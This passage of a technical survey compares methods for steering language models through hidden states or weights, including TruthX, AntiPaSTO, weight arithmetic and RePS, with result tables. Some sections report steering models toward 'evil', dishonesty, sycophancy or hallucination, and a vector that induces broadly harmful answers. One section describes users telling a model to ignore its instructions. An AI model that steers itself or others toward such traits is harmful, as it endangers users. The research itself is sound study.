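Removing the contrastive losses from TruthX eliminates its whole gain, whereas in Causal-Steer it narrowed the difficulty gap by only 7%. TruthX depends on them because its reconstruction loss doesn't use the truth labels, and swapping the labels within a pair doesn't change its editing loss. Only the contrastive loss gives truthful answers to different questions similar codes, and without that similarity the average δ has little meaning. In Causal-Steer, the supervised loss already trains each copy to produce a particular kind of text. Some of the drop in TruthX may also come from the length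 of δ, since TruthX doesn't rescale it and Zhang and colleagues do not report adjusting α for the version without contrastive losses.

The gains were much smaller outside TruthfulQA. With the same trained networks, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 59.6% on Natural Questions, but by only 0.04 points on TriviaQA and by 0.2 to 1.2 points on three sets of factual text completions. TruthX can't add knowledge that the model lacks, which limits how much it can help with ordinary factual questions. The direction may encode caution as well as truth. When the model was asked whether learning music boosts thinking, its unsteered answer was that research suggests it can, which isn't false. With TruthX, the answer included the caveat that the relationship is complex and needs more research.

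The learned networks also work on closely related models. Networks trained on Llama 2 7B Chat raised the accuracy of the original Llama 2 7B from 31.8% to 48.4%, almost as much as networks trained for that model did. On Mistral 7B, which has hidden states of the same size but was trained separately, they lowered accuracy from 32.4% to 22.0%.

### Separating logic from content

*Content-free Logical Modification of Large Language Model* (Wu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) applies nearly the same design to logical validity. Its Logic Control Framework gives each attention or MLP output a content code and a logic code. The training data starts with 540 fallacious arguments from LFUD, a dataset covering 12 types of fallacy in 67 everyday scenarios. GPT-3.5 wrote a valid conclusion for each set of premises, and the researchers checked and corrected these conclusions.

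In the logic space, the anchor and positive are two valid arguments and the negatives are all the invalid ones. A second loss reverses the roles of valid and invalid arguments. The content code has no contrastive loss. Instead, training swaps the logic codes of a valid and an invalid argument with the same premises, and the decoder has to turn each argument's hidden state into the other's.

The way back differs from TruthX in one important respect. The framework adds the average difference between valid and invalid logic codes, decodes once to get x⁺, and takes a step of fixed length η toward it:

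x̂ = x + η(x⁺ − x)/‖x⁺ − x‖

The decoder's error remains in the difference x⁺ − x. If the logic edit shifts the decoded vector by (1, 0) and the decoder's reconstruction of x is off by (0, 2), the step points along (1, 2). A step of length 1 then moves 0.45 along the logic direction and 0.89 along the error. Subtracting the decoding of the unedited codes from x⁺, instead of subtracting x, would remove this error.

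The test used 204 arguments from scenarios not used in training. To judge whether Llama 2's conclusions were valid, the researchers separately used GPT-4 and a model they had trained on LFUD's fallacies.

| Method | Valid, GPT-4 judge | Valid, trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 70.6% | 58.8% |
| Inference-time intervention | 69.6% | 62.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.9% | 78.4% |
| Logic Control Framework | 83.8% | 96.6% |

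The improvement is 13 points by one judge and 38 by the other. GPT-4 is right about 80% of the time on this task, while the trained judge scored above 90% in manual checks. But the trained judge was trained on the same kind of data as the framework, so it may favor features particular to LFUD. By GPT-4's count, the lead over fine-tuning is eight answers out of 204, which could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues did not compare against TruthX, the closest existing method.

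The example answers suggest that "logic" is partly caution here too. Given the premise that many people think the garden needs watering, the steered model's conclusion is that it may need watering but that this isn't certain. In another premise, Anna claims to have finished a report on time, but she took a nap and is a slacker. The steered model's conclusion is that her claim "may not be entirely accurate due to her afternoon nap", which still treats the nap as evidence against her, but in milder wording. Steering the other way makes the conclusions blunter, and Wu and colleagues describe them as more absolute.

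The training data could easily produce such a confound. GPT-3.5 drafted every valid conclusion, while every invalid one came from LFUD, so anything typical of GPT-3.5's writing separates the two groups as well as validity does. Matching the premises doesn't remove this confound, which is in the conclusions. A direct check would be to have one author write both the valid and invalid conclusions, with the same amount of hedging in each.

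The effect of the contrastive loss depends on the task. Without it, accuracy at choosing a valid conclusion from four options fell from 75.0% to 51.5%, the same as the unsteered score, but the trained judge still rated about 94% of generated conclusions valid. Because the step always has length η, the edit is just as large when the logic direction carries little information. The judge's ratings may stay high because the decoder's error pulls hidden states toward those of the training arguments, producing a style that the judge rates as valid.

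### AntiPaSTO: comparing two settings of one adapter

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) trains an adapter that steers the model by itself. The original weights stay frozen, but the effective weights change whenever steering is on, so this method only partly belongs with the others. Each training example is a pair of prompts that differ only in a persona phrase, such as "You are honest" and "You are dishonest". The examples need no answers, and processing stops before the model starts to respond. This fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that hidden states just before an answer can steer better than those within it.

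The adapter has a coefficient α, which is 1 or −1 for the two directions of steering and 0 for the base model. Let g(α) be the hidden state for the honest prompt minus that for the dishonest one at a given setting. The loss looks at how the adapter changes this gap:

δ₊ = g(1) − g(0)

δ₋ = g(−1) − g(0)

a = cos(δ₊, g(0)) × cos(δ₋, g(0)) × c

Here c is the fraction of the change that lies in a chosen eight-dimensional subspace. Its directions distinguish the two prompts, can be changed by the adapter, and hold information that the model computes in middle layers but mostly discards before the output. Training makes a as negative as possible, which requires one setting to widen the original gap and the other to narrow or reverse it. For example, if g(0) is (1, 0), g(1) is (1.5, 0) and g(−1) is (0.6, 0), the changes from g(0) are (0.5, 0) and (−0.4, 0). Their cosines with g(0) are 1 and −1,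 so a reaches its minimum of −1. If both settings widened the gap, a would be 1.

InfoNCE compares an anchor with other examples, whereas this loss compares one pair of prompts under two settings. It uses no batch of negatives and no temperature. It depends on the base model's gap g(0), so unlike InfoNCE, it changes when all the adapted hidden states rotate together.

If the adapter added one fixed vector to both hidden states, the vector would cancel in g(α), and both changes would be zero. The loss therefore can't reward a plain steering vector added at the layer where the loss is computed, only a change that affects honest and dishonest prompts differently.

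### Constraints on coherence and order

Two constraints connect the hidden states to the model's output. The first limits how far the adapter may shift the probabilities of the next token. The limit on the share of probability that may move is

0.3√(H + 0.1)

where H measures the base model's uncertainty about the next token. When the base model is certain, H is 0 and at most 9.5% of the probability may move. At H = 2, the limit is 43%. The penalty is zero within the limit and grows steeply beyond it.

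The second constraint requires the two settings to change the model's preference between the honest and dishonest versions in opposite directions. Without it, an adapter with almost no effect could score well, because cosines ignore length. Clark turns the constraint on only halfway through training. When it was active from the start, the main score fell from about 15 to below 1. Neither the loss nor the constraint determines which sign means honest, so a small labelled set is needed afterwards to identify it.

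The adapter rotates and rescales the main directions in which selected weight matrices transform their input. In Clark's experiments, LoRA and five related adapters either learned nothing or exploited loopholes in the loss. Some of those attempts used a separate adapter for each direction, so having two copies is probably not why LoRA works in Causal-Steer. Causal-Steer's next-token loss is a more likely reason.

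### AntiPaSTO's results and side effects

Clark trained the adapter on 800 prompt pairs and tested it on DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with values such as loyalty. The model answers yes or no, and a successful intervention changes answers that depend on honesty but leaves unrelated answers unchanged. The next table gives the results for Gemma 3 1B.

| Method | Steering F1 | Honesty answers changed | Changed the wrong way | Control answers changed |
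|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 31.2 | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% |
| Simple prompting | 4.5 | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Arithmetic steering | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Steering F1 is Clark's own score, which rewards correct changes and penalises wrong or unrelated ones. AntiPaSTO clearly has the best Steering F1, but the last column shows a serious problem. The adapter changed answers to the control questions, on topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours, more often than the answers it was meant to change. In an example run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, moving from −1 to 1 shifted the honesty score by 0.8, the mathematics score by 1.0 and the preference score by 1.6. The adapter evidently changes something broader than honesty, even though the prompts in each pair differ only in the persona phrase. Matching the prompts this closely removes confounds from the data but doesn't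 prevent the intervention from having side effects.

Results also depend heavily on the random starting point and the model. Default settings often fail on models above 4 billion parameters. After a search over settings, the best run on Gemma 3 12B scored 43.9, against 17.2 for prompting, but the best run on Llama 3.1 8B scored only 9.4, against 19.9 for prompting. The prompts were simple instructions to be honest or dishonest, not carefully written ones, so the comparison favours steering. *AntiPaSTO*'s ICML 2026 abstract also reports that the method beat prompting on five of six value axes, which extends the evidence beyond honesty.

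### How these methods compare with tuning two copies

| Method | What training changes | What paired examples share | Change to the hidden state | Risk on the way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-Steer | Two temporary adapters | Nothing required | One fixed vector per layer | Filtering and averaging can lose the attribute |
| Linear map for syntax | One matrix | Sentence structure | None | The map discards most directions |
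| TruthX | Encoders and a decoder | Question and token | Varies by token | The decoder may not express the full change |
| Logic Control Framework | Encoders and a decoder | Premises | Varies by token, fixed length | Decoder error enters the step |
| AntiPaSTO | One permanent adapter | Everything except the persona | Varies with the input | None, because it needs no decoder |

Only Causal-Steer and AntiPaSTO use the model's output during training. TruthX and the Logic Control Framework fit their networks to recorded hidden states, without testing how edits affect the later layers. The strong effect of reversing δ shows that this can still work, presumably because the editing loss trains edits to match hidden states that the model produces.

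Learning a separate map requires more closely matched examples. TruthX would be awkward to use for difficulty because it trains on the words that two answers share, and a beginner's and an expert's answer share mostly common words such as "the". Those words' hidden states carry some context, but training would ignore the technical vocabulary itself. Causal-Steer can in principle use unmatched sets, although its main tests didn't.

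A change that varies by token can suit the context better than a fixed vector, but it takes more computation. With the layer sizes in TruthX, running both encoders once and the decoder twice takes about 42 million multiplications for each edited output. Editing ten outputs takes 420 million, which adds roughly 6% to the computation of a 7-billion-parameter model, while a fixed vector adds almost nothing. Averaging Δ over many tokens would turn TruthX into an ordinary steering vector and show whether the variation is worth the extra computation, but Zhang and colleagues do not report this test.

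In later work on truthfulness, *TruthFlow* (2025) trains a model to generate a separate correction vector for each query. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* instead trains a single vector, with the model's weights fixed, so that truthful and hallucinated outputs form separate clusters. It aims to detect hallucinations rather than correct them.

In TruthX, everything the decoder receives passes through 1,024 numbers, a quarter as many as in the hidden state. Adding Δ to the original x preserves the detail that this bottleneck discards, but Δ can only contain changes the decoder has learned to make. Causal-Steer needs no decoder, so it can capture changes that a small decoder would miss, but it can also capture any unwanted behavior that tuning added.

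## Finding the direction without a contrastive loss

Causal-Steer worked almost as well when Wang and colleagues removed the contrastive loss from its training. Several other methods use no contrastive loss on hidden states. Some subtract the weights of tuned models, some rely on ordinary fine-tuning or better examples, and some train a vector on the text it makes the model produce. Their results give an idea of how much the contrastive loss helps.

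### Subtracting weights instead of hidden states

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, begin much as Causal-Steer does, with two fine-tuned copies of a model that have learned opposite behaviours. To make the training data, they give the model simple questions along with a system prompt, a standing instruction, that asks for a trait such as sycophancy. They repeat this with a system prompt that asks for the opposite. They then delete the system prompts and train one LoRA adapter on each set of answers. The direction is the difference between the two sets of weights:

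w = θ₊ − θ₋

Adding a multiple of w to the original model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Fierro and Roger call this contrastive weight steering, where "contrastive" again refers to the examples, not the loss.

The method is close to weight interpolation, which blends the two copies, but it has a different starting point. Let a be the change that separates the copies and c the change they share, such as a habit of giving short answers. The copies are then θ₀ + a + c and θ₀ − a + c, where θ₀ is the original model. A blend with share α of the positive copy is

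θ₀ + c + (2α − 1)a

whereas adding αw to the original model gives θ₀ + 2αa. Every blend contains c, but contrastive weight steering cancels it. In the Causal-Steer experiments, weight interpolation gave answers of only about 100 tokens, much like its training data. Starting from the original model might have avoided this. Neither method removes a topic that is more common in one training set than in the other, because that topic is part of a.

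Fierro and Roger compared their method, weight steering, with adding mean-difference vectors to the activations. On sycophancy questions unlike the training data, the activation vectors were surprisingly weak, and weight steering worked better, especially at changing the substance of an answer as well as its tone. They also steered models toward "evil" behaviour and gave them multiple-choice questions about ethical choices. Activation steering carried over less well than weight steering when the model answered directly, and when the model reasoned first, its reasoning and final answer disagreed more often. The tests covered only one kind of activation steering, and the checks for side effects were narrow.

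*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent comparison. A language model scored each trait from 0 to 100, and each method used the strongest setting that still gave reasonably coherent text. The last column shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, after weight steering with two fine-tunes. The unedited models scored 77% (Llama) and 79% (Qwen).

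| Model and trait | Mean difference added to activations | Mean difference written into weights | One fine-tune minus base | Two opposed fine-tunes | Maths after two fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, evil | 14 | 63 | 96 | 91 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 62 | 99 | 95 | 99 | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 64 | 95 | 90 | 87 | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, evil | 9 | 62 | 74 | 66 | 77% |
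| Qwen 2.5 7B, hallucination | 89 | 100 | 74 | 100 | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, sycophancy | 90 | 90 | 60 | 91 | 64% |

Two opposed fine-tunes beat activation steering in all six tests, though barely for sycophancy in Qwen. But they could also do far more damage, as when Perin and colleagues subtracted the hallucination direction from Llama to suppress the trait and its mathematics accuracy fell to 0.3%. When activation steering amplified a trait, accuracy never fell below 71%.

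The second fine-tune helped mainly with suppression. Two fine-tunes beat one in only half of the tests above, but they suppressed all three traits better in Llama, leaving scores of 2, 3 and 25, compared with 9, 26 and 32 with one.

Perin and colleagues' own method, shown in the column for the mean difference written into weights, needs no fine-tuning. It scales a mean difference s to length one and adds αsrᵀ to a weight matrix, where r is a vector computed from that matrix and its typical input. For an input x, the output then shifts by α(r · x)s, so the direction is fixed but the distance depends on the input. This raised the "evil" score in Llama from 14 to 63. Much of the advantage of weight steering may therefore come from how it applies the change, rather than from fine-tuning finding a better direction. The edit also acts on the attention outputs, which could account for some of the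 gain.

### Style Arithmetic

*Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same subtraction for style. GPT-4o-mini writes two contrasting answers to each of 7,000 everyday instructions, such as a concise one and a verbose one. The researchers fine-tune one copy of Qwen2.5-3B on each set of answers and subtract the weights. They do this for length, word difficulty, sentence complexity, sentiment and politeness.

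The resulting models can go beyond their training data. In one example, a description of a teacher, the copies trained on easy and difficult words averaged 1.60 and 1.94 syllables per word. Style Arithmetic's answers ranged from 1.12 to 2.31 syllables per word, with the teacher described as "an exemplary pedagogue" at the difficult end.

As a baseline, they mixed the two copies' hidden states at every layer instead of their weights. This is close to steering with the same-text difference, except that the shift is recomputed for every token instead of being reduced to a single vector. The two approaches worked about equally well. The normalised average squared error from perfectly linear control was 0.0067 for hidden states and 0.0073 for weights. After they transferred the styles to the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, each unit of strength had on average 58% of its original effect with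 either approach.

So with the same two tuned copies, combining weights seems to work about as well as combining hidden states, as long as the shift can vary with the text. The weaker activation vectors in the other two papers were fixed and were computed without tuning, and either difference could explain their results. Combining weights takes much less compute. It requires two fine-tunes per style and one sum over the parameters, and the model then runs at its normal speed. Mixing hidden states requires running two models for every answer, or three when transferring a style to another model.

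Matched instructions keep the topic the same in both training sets, but the styles still overlap. For example, the length direction also changes sentence complexity. For their main test of combined styles, Wang, Zhou and colleagues chose the six pairs that interfered least, so those results show the method at its best. They did not compare the method with ordinary activation steering.

### Averaging the differences after ordinary fine-tuning

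Cao and colleagues come closest to Causal-Steer without its contrastive loss. Besides the principal-component version described earlier, they tested a plain average. They fine-tuned a LoRA adapter for Qwen3.5-27B on examples of insecure code, then ran 6,000 of the coding requests through the tuned and base models. With h_f and h_b for the two models' hidden states, the vector for each layer is

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ [h_f(xᵢ, t) − h_b(xᵢ, t)]

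where N is the number of prompts and nᵢ is the number of tokens in prompt i. There is no opposite copy, and the average covers only the request, whereas Causal-Steer averages over the answer.

Cao and colleagues found that such a vector caused emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow flaw. The base model almost never gave coherent harmful answers, but the steered model gave them in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice also made harmful answers more common.

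The steered model was harmful more often overall than the fine-tuned model, but the researchers had added the vector at three times its natural length, so the higher rate doesn't show that the vector is a purer version of what fine-tuning learned. The steered model's harmful answers also contained less irrelevant code than the fine-tuned model's. This result is more telling, because it suggests that averaging kept the broad trait and lost some of the narrow subject matter, even though every prompt was about code.

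These results show that a strong vector can be found without a contrastive loss or a second copy of the model. The single-sided variant of Causal-Steer also supports this. But Cao and colleagues did not compare their vector with a mean difference, so it is unclear how much the fine-tuning contributed. They also did not train a second copy on secure code, which would have cancelled the effects of training on code that don't depend on whether the code is secure.

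### Removing confounds after the fact

Other methods try to refine the mean difference without tuning the model. Contrastive Covariance Steering, by Xenos and colleagues, does this with labelled examples of several other concepts. It first computes the target concept's displacement δ from the grand mean, which is the average of all the concepts' averages.

Subtracting a grand mean is enough in some cases. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) computes an average hidden state for each language from texts that are translations of one another, then subtracts the average over all languages. Since the content is the same in every language, the subtraction removes it. With unmatched texts, each concept keeps its own typical topics, so Xenos and colleagues add a second step. For each concept c, they compute the scatter around the grand mean μ,

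S_c = average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ

and then compare the target with the others:

A = S_target − r × (average S_c of the other concepts)

The weight r sets how strongly to penalise directions along which the other concepts vary. The k leading eigenvectors of A are the directions along which the target varies most relative to the others. The steering vector is WWᵀδ, where the columns of W are these eigenvectors.

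In the two-axis example, the formal texts have an average of (1, 0.6), and we place the grand mean at (0, 0). The formal texts have a scatter of 1 along each axis, with a cross term of 0.6. We assume that the other concepts have an average scatter of 0.1 along formality and 1 along topic, with no cross term. If r is 1, A has the rows (0.9, 0.6) and (0.6, 0), and its leading direction is (2, 1). This direction is 27 degrees from the formality axis, only slightly closer than δ, which is 31 degrees away. If r is 10, the angle falls to 4 degrees.

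The correction works only if the other concepts also vary in topic. If they didn't vary in topic at all, the same calculation with r = 1 would give an angle of 47 degrees, which is worse than no correction. A habit of phrasing that appears only in the target's examples could cause the same problem.

In the planted-topic test, the projected vector lost only 12% of its score, compared with 46% without projection. It scored 0.543, close to the result with known topic labels, and its cosine with the topic direction was only 0.071. This is the most direct evidence that any of these methods removes a confound. However, the test somewhat favours the method because Xenos and colleagues found the topic groups by clustering hidden states, where the planted topic was bound to be prominent.

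The method also beat six other activation methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. On AxBench, which scores answers from 0 to 2, it scored 75% to 151% higher than the mean difference. Prompting did better than the method on AxBench, with 1.03 against 0.84 on Gemma 2 9B, but worse on truthfulness, personality and emotion. Xenos and colleagues gave their method an advantage by tuning k and r separately for each concept, but with k fixed at 32 and r at 1, it still beat every baseline in 10 of the 12 combinations.

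Its effect also lasted through long conversations. After 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, 80% of replies still expressed the concept in fluent text, compared with 10% for the mean difference and 71% for a system prompt.

The projection requires no training, and examples of 5 to 10 other concepts provide most of the benefit. Results peaked at 20 concepts and declined at 50, perhaps because a large pool includes concepts related to the target. The projection also improved the ordinary mean difference by 0.28 to 0.36 points on AxBench. It could in principle be applied to a vector from two tuned copies, but Xenos and colleagues did not try this.

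*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each positive hidden state with its nearest negative, much as hard-negative selection would, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder rebuilds each difference vector from a small number of learned directions. Researchers can then steer with each direction in turn to see what it does, and discard the unwanted ones. This protects against confounds that nobody labelled in advance, provided somebody recognises them in the output.

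### Building better contrasts automatically

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, try to keep confounds out of the examples. Their method steers a model from one word or behaviour toward another, using contrasts built from lists of clues. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", for example, they have the model guess a word from each of two lists of clues. The positive list includes "teller" and "account", the negative list includes "bonds" and "reserve", and both include "money" and "finance". The shared clues keep both prompts in the same subject area.

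WordNet, a database of word meanings, supplies related words, and GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words. Four filters then reduce these to about 130:

- A rule-based filter removes lists that contain the answer or a near-synonym, and pairs whose lengths differ by more than two tokens.
- GPT-4o checks that the clues fit the intended words.
- A simple classifier has to be able to tell the positive and negative lists apart from the model's hidden states.
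- The last filter removes near-duplicates.

The steering vector is the mean difference in last-token activations over the remaining pairs. The classifier filter may be somewhat unreliable, since a confound can also make two sets easy to separate. The length rule and the shared clues should limit this risk.

The researchers also tested refusal and honesty in Llama 3.1 8B, using three hand-picked source words for each. They compared the results with those of contrastive activation addition, which takes the same kind of average over multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 2. A lower score is better on ordinary requests, where the behaviour is out of place.

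| Method | Refusal, harmful requests | Refusal, ordinary requests | Honesty, leading claims | Honesty, ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Clue lists | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

The clue lists gave a stronger intended effect and roughly half the score where no effect was wanted. Both methods subtract averages, so most of the improvement probably comes from the contrasts, although averaging the vectors for three source words may have helped. Wang, Cowley and colleagues call these behavioural results preliminary. It is unclear how well clue lists would work for formality, because clues for the word "formal" evoke the idea without being written formally.

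### Contrasting outputs instead of hidden states

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also trains a steering vector directly, using Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). Training adjusts only the vector w, not the model's weights. Each example pairs an instruction with an ordinary answer y and an answer y_c that includes the target concept. Each concept has 72 examples, and GPT-4o-mini writes the y_c answers.

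Let ℓ(y) be the average log-probability per token that the steered model gives to an answer. One half of the loss is −log σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function and

Δ = β ℓ(y_c) − ℓ(y)

The weight β is at least 1 and is larger when the unsteered model gives the concept answer a low probability. With β at 1, averages of −2 for y_c and −1 for y give a Δ of −1 and a loss of 1.31. If the vector changes the averages to −1.2 and −1.7, Δ rises to 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47.

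The other half trains the vector for suppression. It removes the hidden state's positive component along w,

h′ = h − max(0, h · w) w/‖w‖²

and then favours the ordinary answer over the concept answer.

This loss contrasts a preferred answer with a rejected one, but it never compares hidden states with each other, so they can take any arrangement that makes the preferred answer more likely. It avoids the rotation problem of InfoNCE because a vector that points the wrong way in the hidden states has the wrong effect on the later layers, which raises the loss. Pairing the answers gives the usual protection against confounds. Both answers respond to the same instruction, so they share a topic, but training can still use anything else that is typical of the concept answers.

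For comparison, Wu, Yu and colleagues also trained vectors with ordinary next-token prediction on the concept answers. The table shows AxBench scores for single vectors. The mean-difference scores come from the original AxBench paper.

| Model and layer | Mean difference | Next-token prediction | RePS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.297 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.698 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.178 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.731 |
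| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.322 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 1.075 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.158 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 1.072 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | – | 1.219 | 1.230 | 1.486 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | – | 1.228 | 1.269 | 1.547 |

A vector trained on outputs scores at least twice as high as the mean difference. Adding the contrast between answers raises the score by only another 1% to 14%, and the smallest gains could be noise, since repeated runs differed by up to 0.05. Similarly, in Causal-Steer, most of the gain came from next-token prediction.

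An earlier preference loss, BiPO, scored only about 0.2 on the Gemma 2 models. It measures progress relative to the unsteered model, and Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect this keeps the steered model too close to its normal behaviour. Training on a contrast between outputs therefore does not guarantee good steering.

Prompting usually outperforms RePS, but users can override a prompt more easily than a vector. When users told Gemma 3 27B to ignore its instructions, RePS scored 0.734 at suppressing a concept, compared with 0.275 for a system prompt placed before the user's message. The main drawback of RePS is the search for good training settings, which took 72 trial runs for each kind of intervention and loss on the Gemma 2 models and 168 on the Gemma 3 models.

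### Direct comparisons and gaps

Most of these methods have outperformed a mean difference in direct tests. Weight steering, Contrastive Covariance Steering, AutoLexSteer and Causal-Steer each did so in their own experiments. Causal-Steer also outperformed weight interpolation, but none of these papers compares Causal-Steer with contrastive weight steering, Contrastive Covariance Steering or RePS.

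Scores from different papers can't replace a direct comparison, even on the same benchmark. Xenos and colleagues report an AxBench score of 0.48 for the mean difference on Gemma 2 9B, but its highest score in the table above is 0.32. The two sets of experiments differ in which layers are steered and how long the answers are, among other differences. We therefore can't tell from the scores of 0.84 for Contrastive Covariance Steering and 0.892 for RePS which method is better.

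Two missing experiments would best test whether the contrastive loss is worth its extra complexity. One would compare subtracting the weights of two adapters with extracting a fixed activation vector from the same pair. The other would repeat the planted-topic test on Causal-Steer, with and without its contrastive loss, and include Contrastive Covariance Steering as a baseline.

| Method | Data needed | Training needed | Protection against confounds | Evidence |
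|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-Steer | Two contrasting sets of texts | Two adapters, with a small contrastive term | Choice of negatives, same-text subtraction, sign reversal | Beats the mean difference and weight interpolation, but has no test with skewed topics |
| Contrastive weight steering | Answers with a trait and with its opposite | Two adapters | Cancels what both copies learn | Beats activation steering in six tests, with occasional severe damage to mathematics |
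| Style Arithmetic | Two answers to each instruction | Two fine-tunes | Matched instructions, plus the same cancellation | Nearly linear control of five styles, but no comparison with a steering vector |
| Averaged same-text differences | One set of examples, plus prompts | One adapter | Cancels only the content of the text being read | Strong effects in 16 categories, but no comparison with a mean difference |
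| Contrastive Covariance Steering | Labelled examples of the target and several other concepts | None | Removes directions along which other concepts vary more | Best activation method in 12 settings, and a 12% loss with a planted topic |
| AutoLexSteer | Related words and generated clue lists | None | Shared clues and filters | Beats multiple-choice contrasts on two behaviours |
| RePS | 72 pairs of answers per concept | One vector | Both answers share an instruction | Beats next-token training by 1% to 14% for single vectors |
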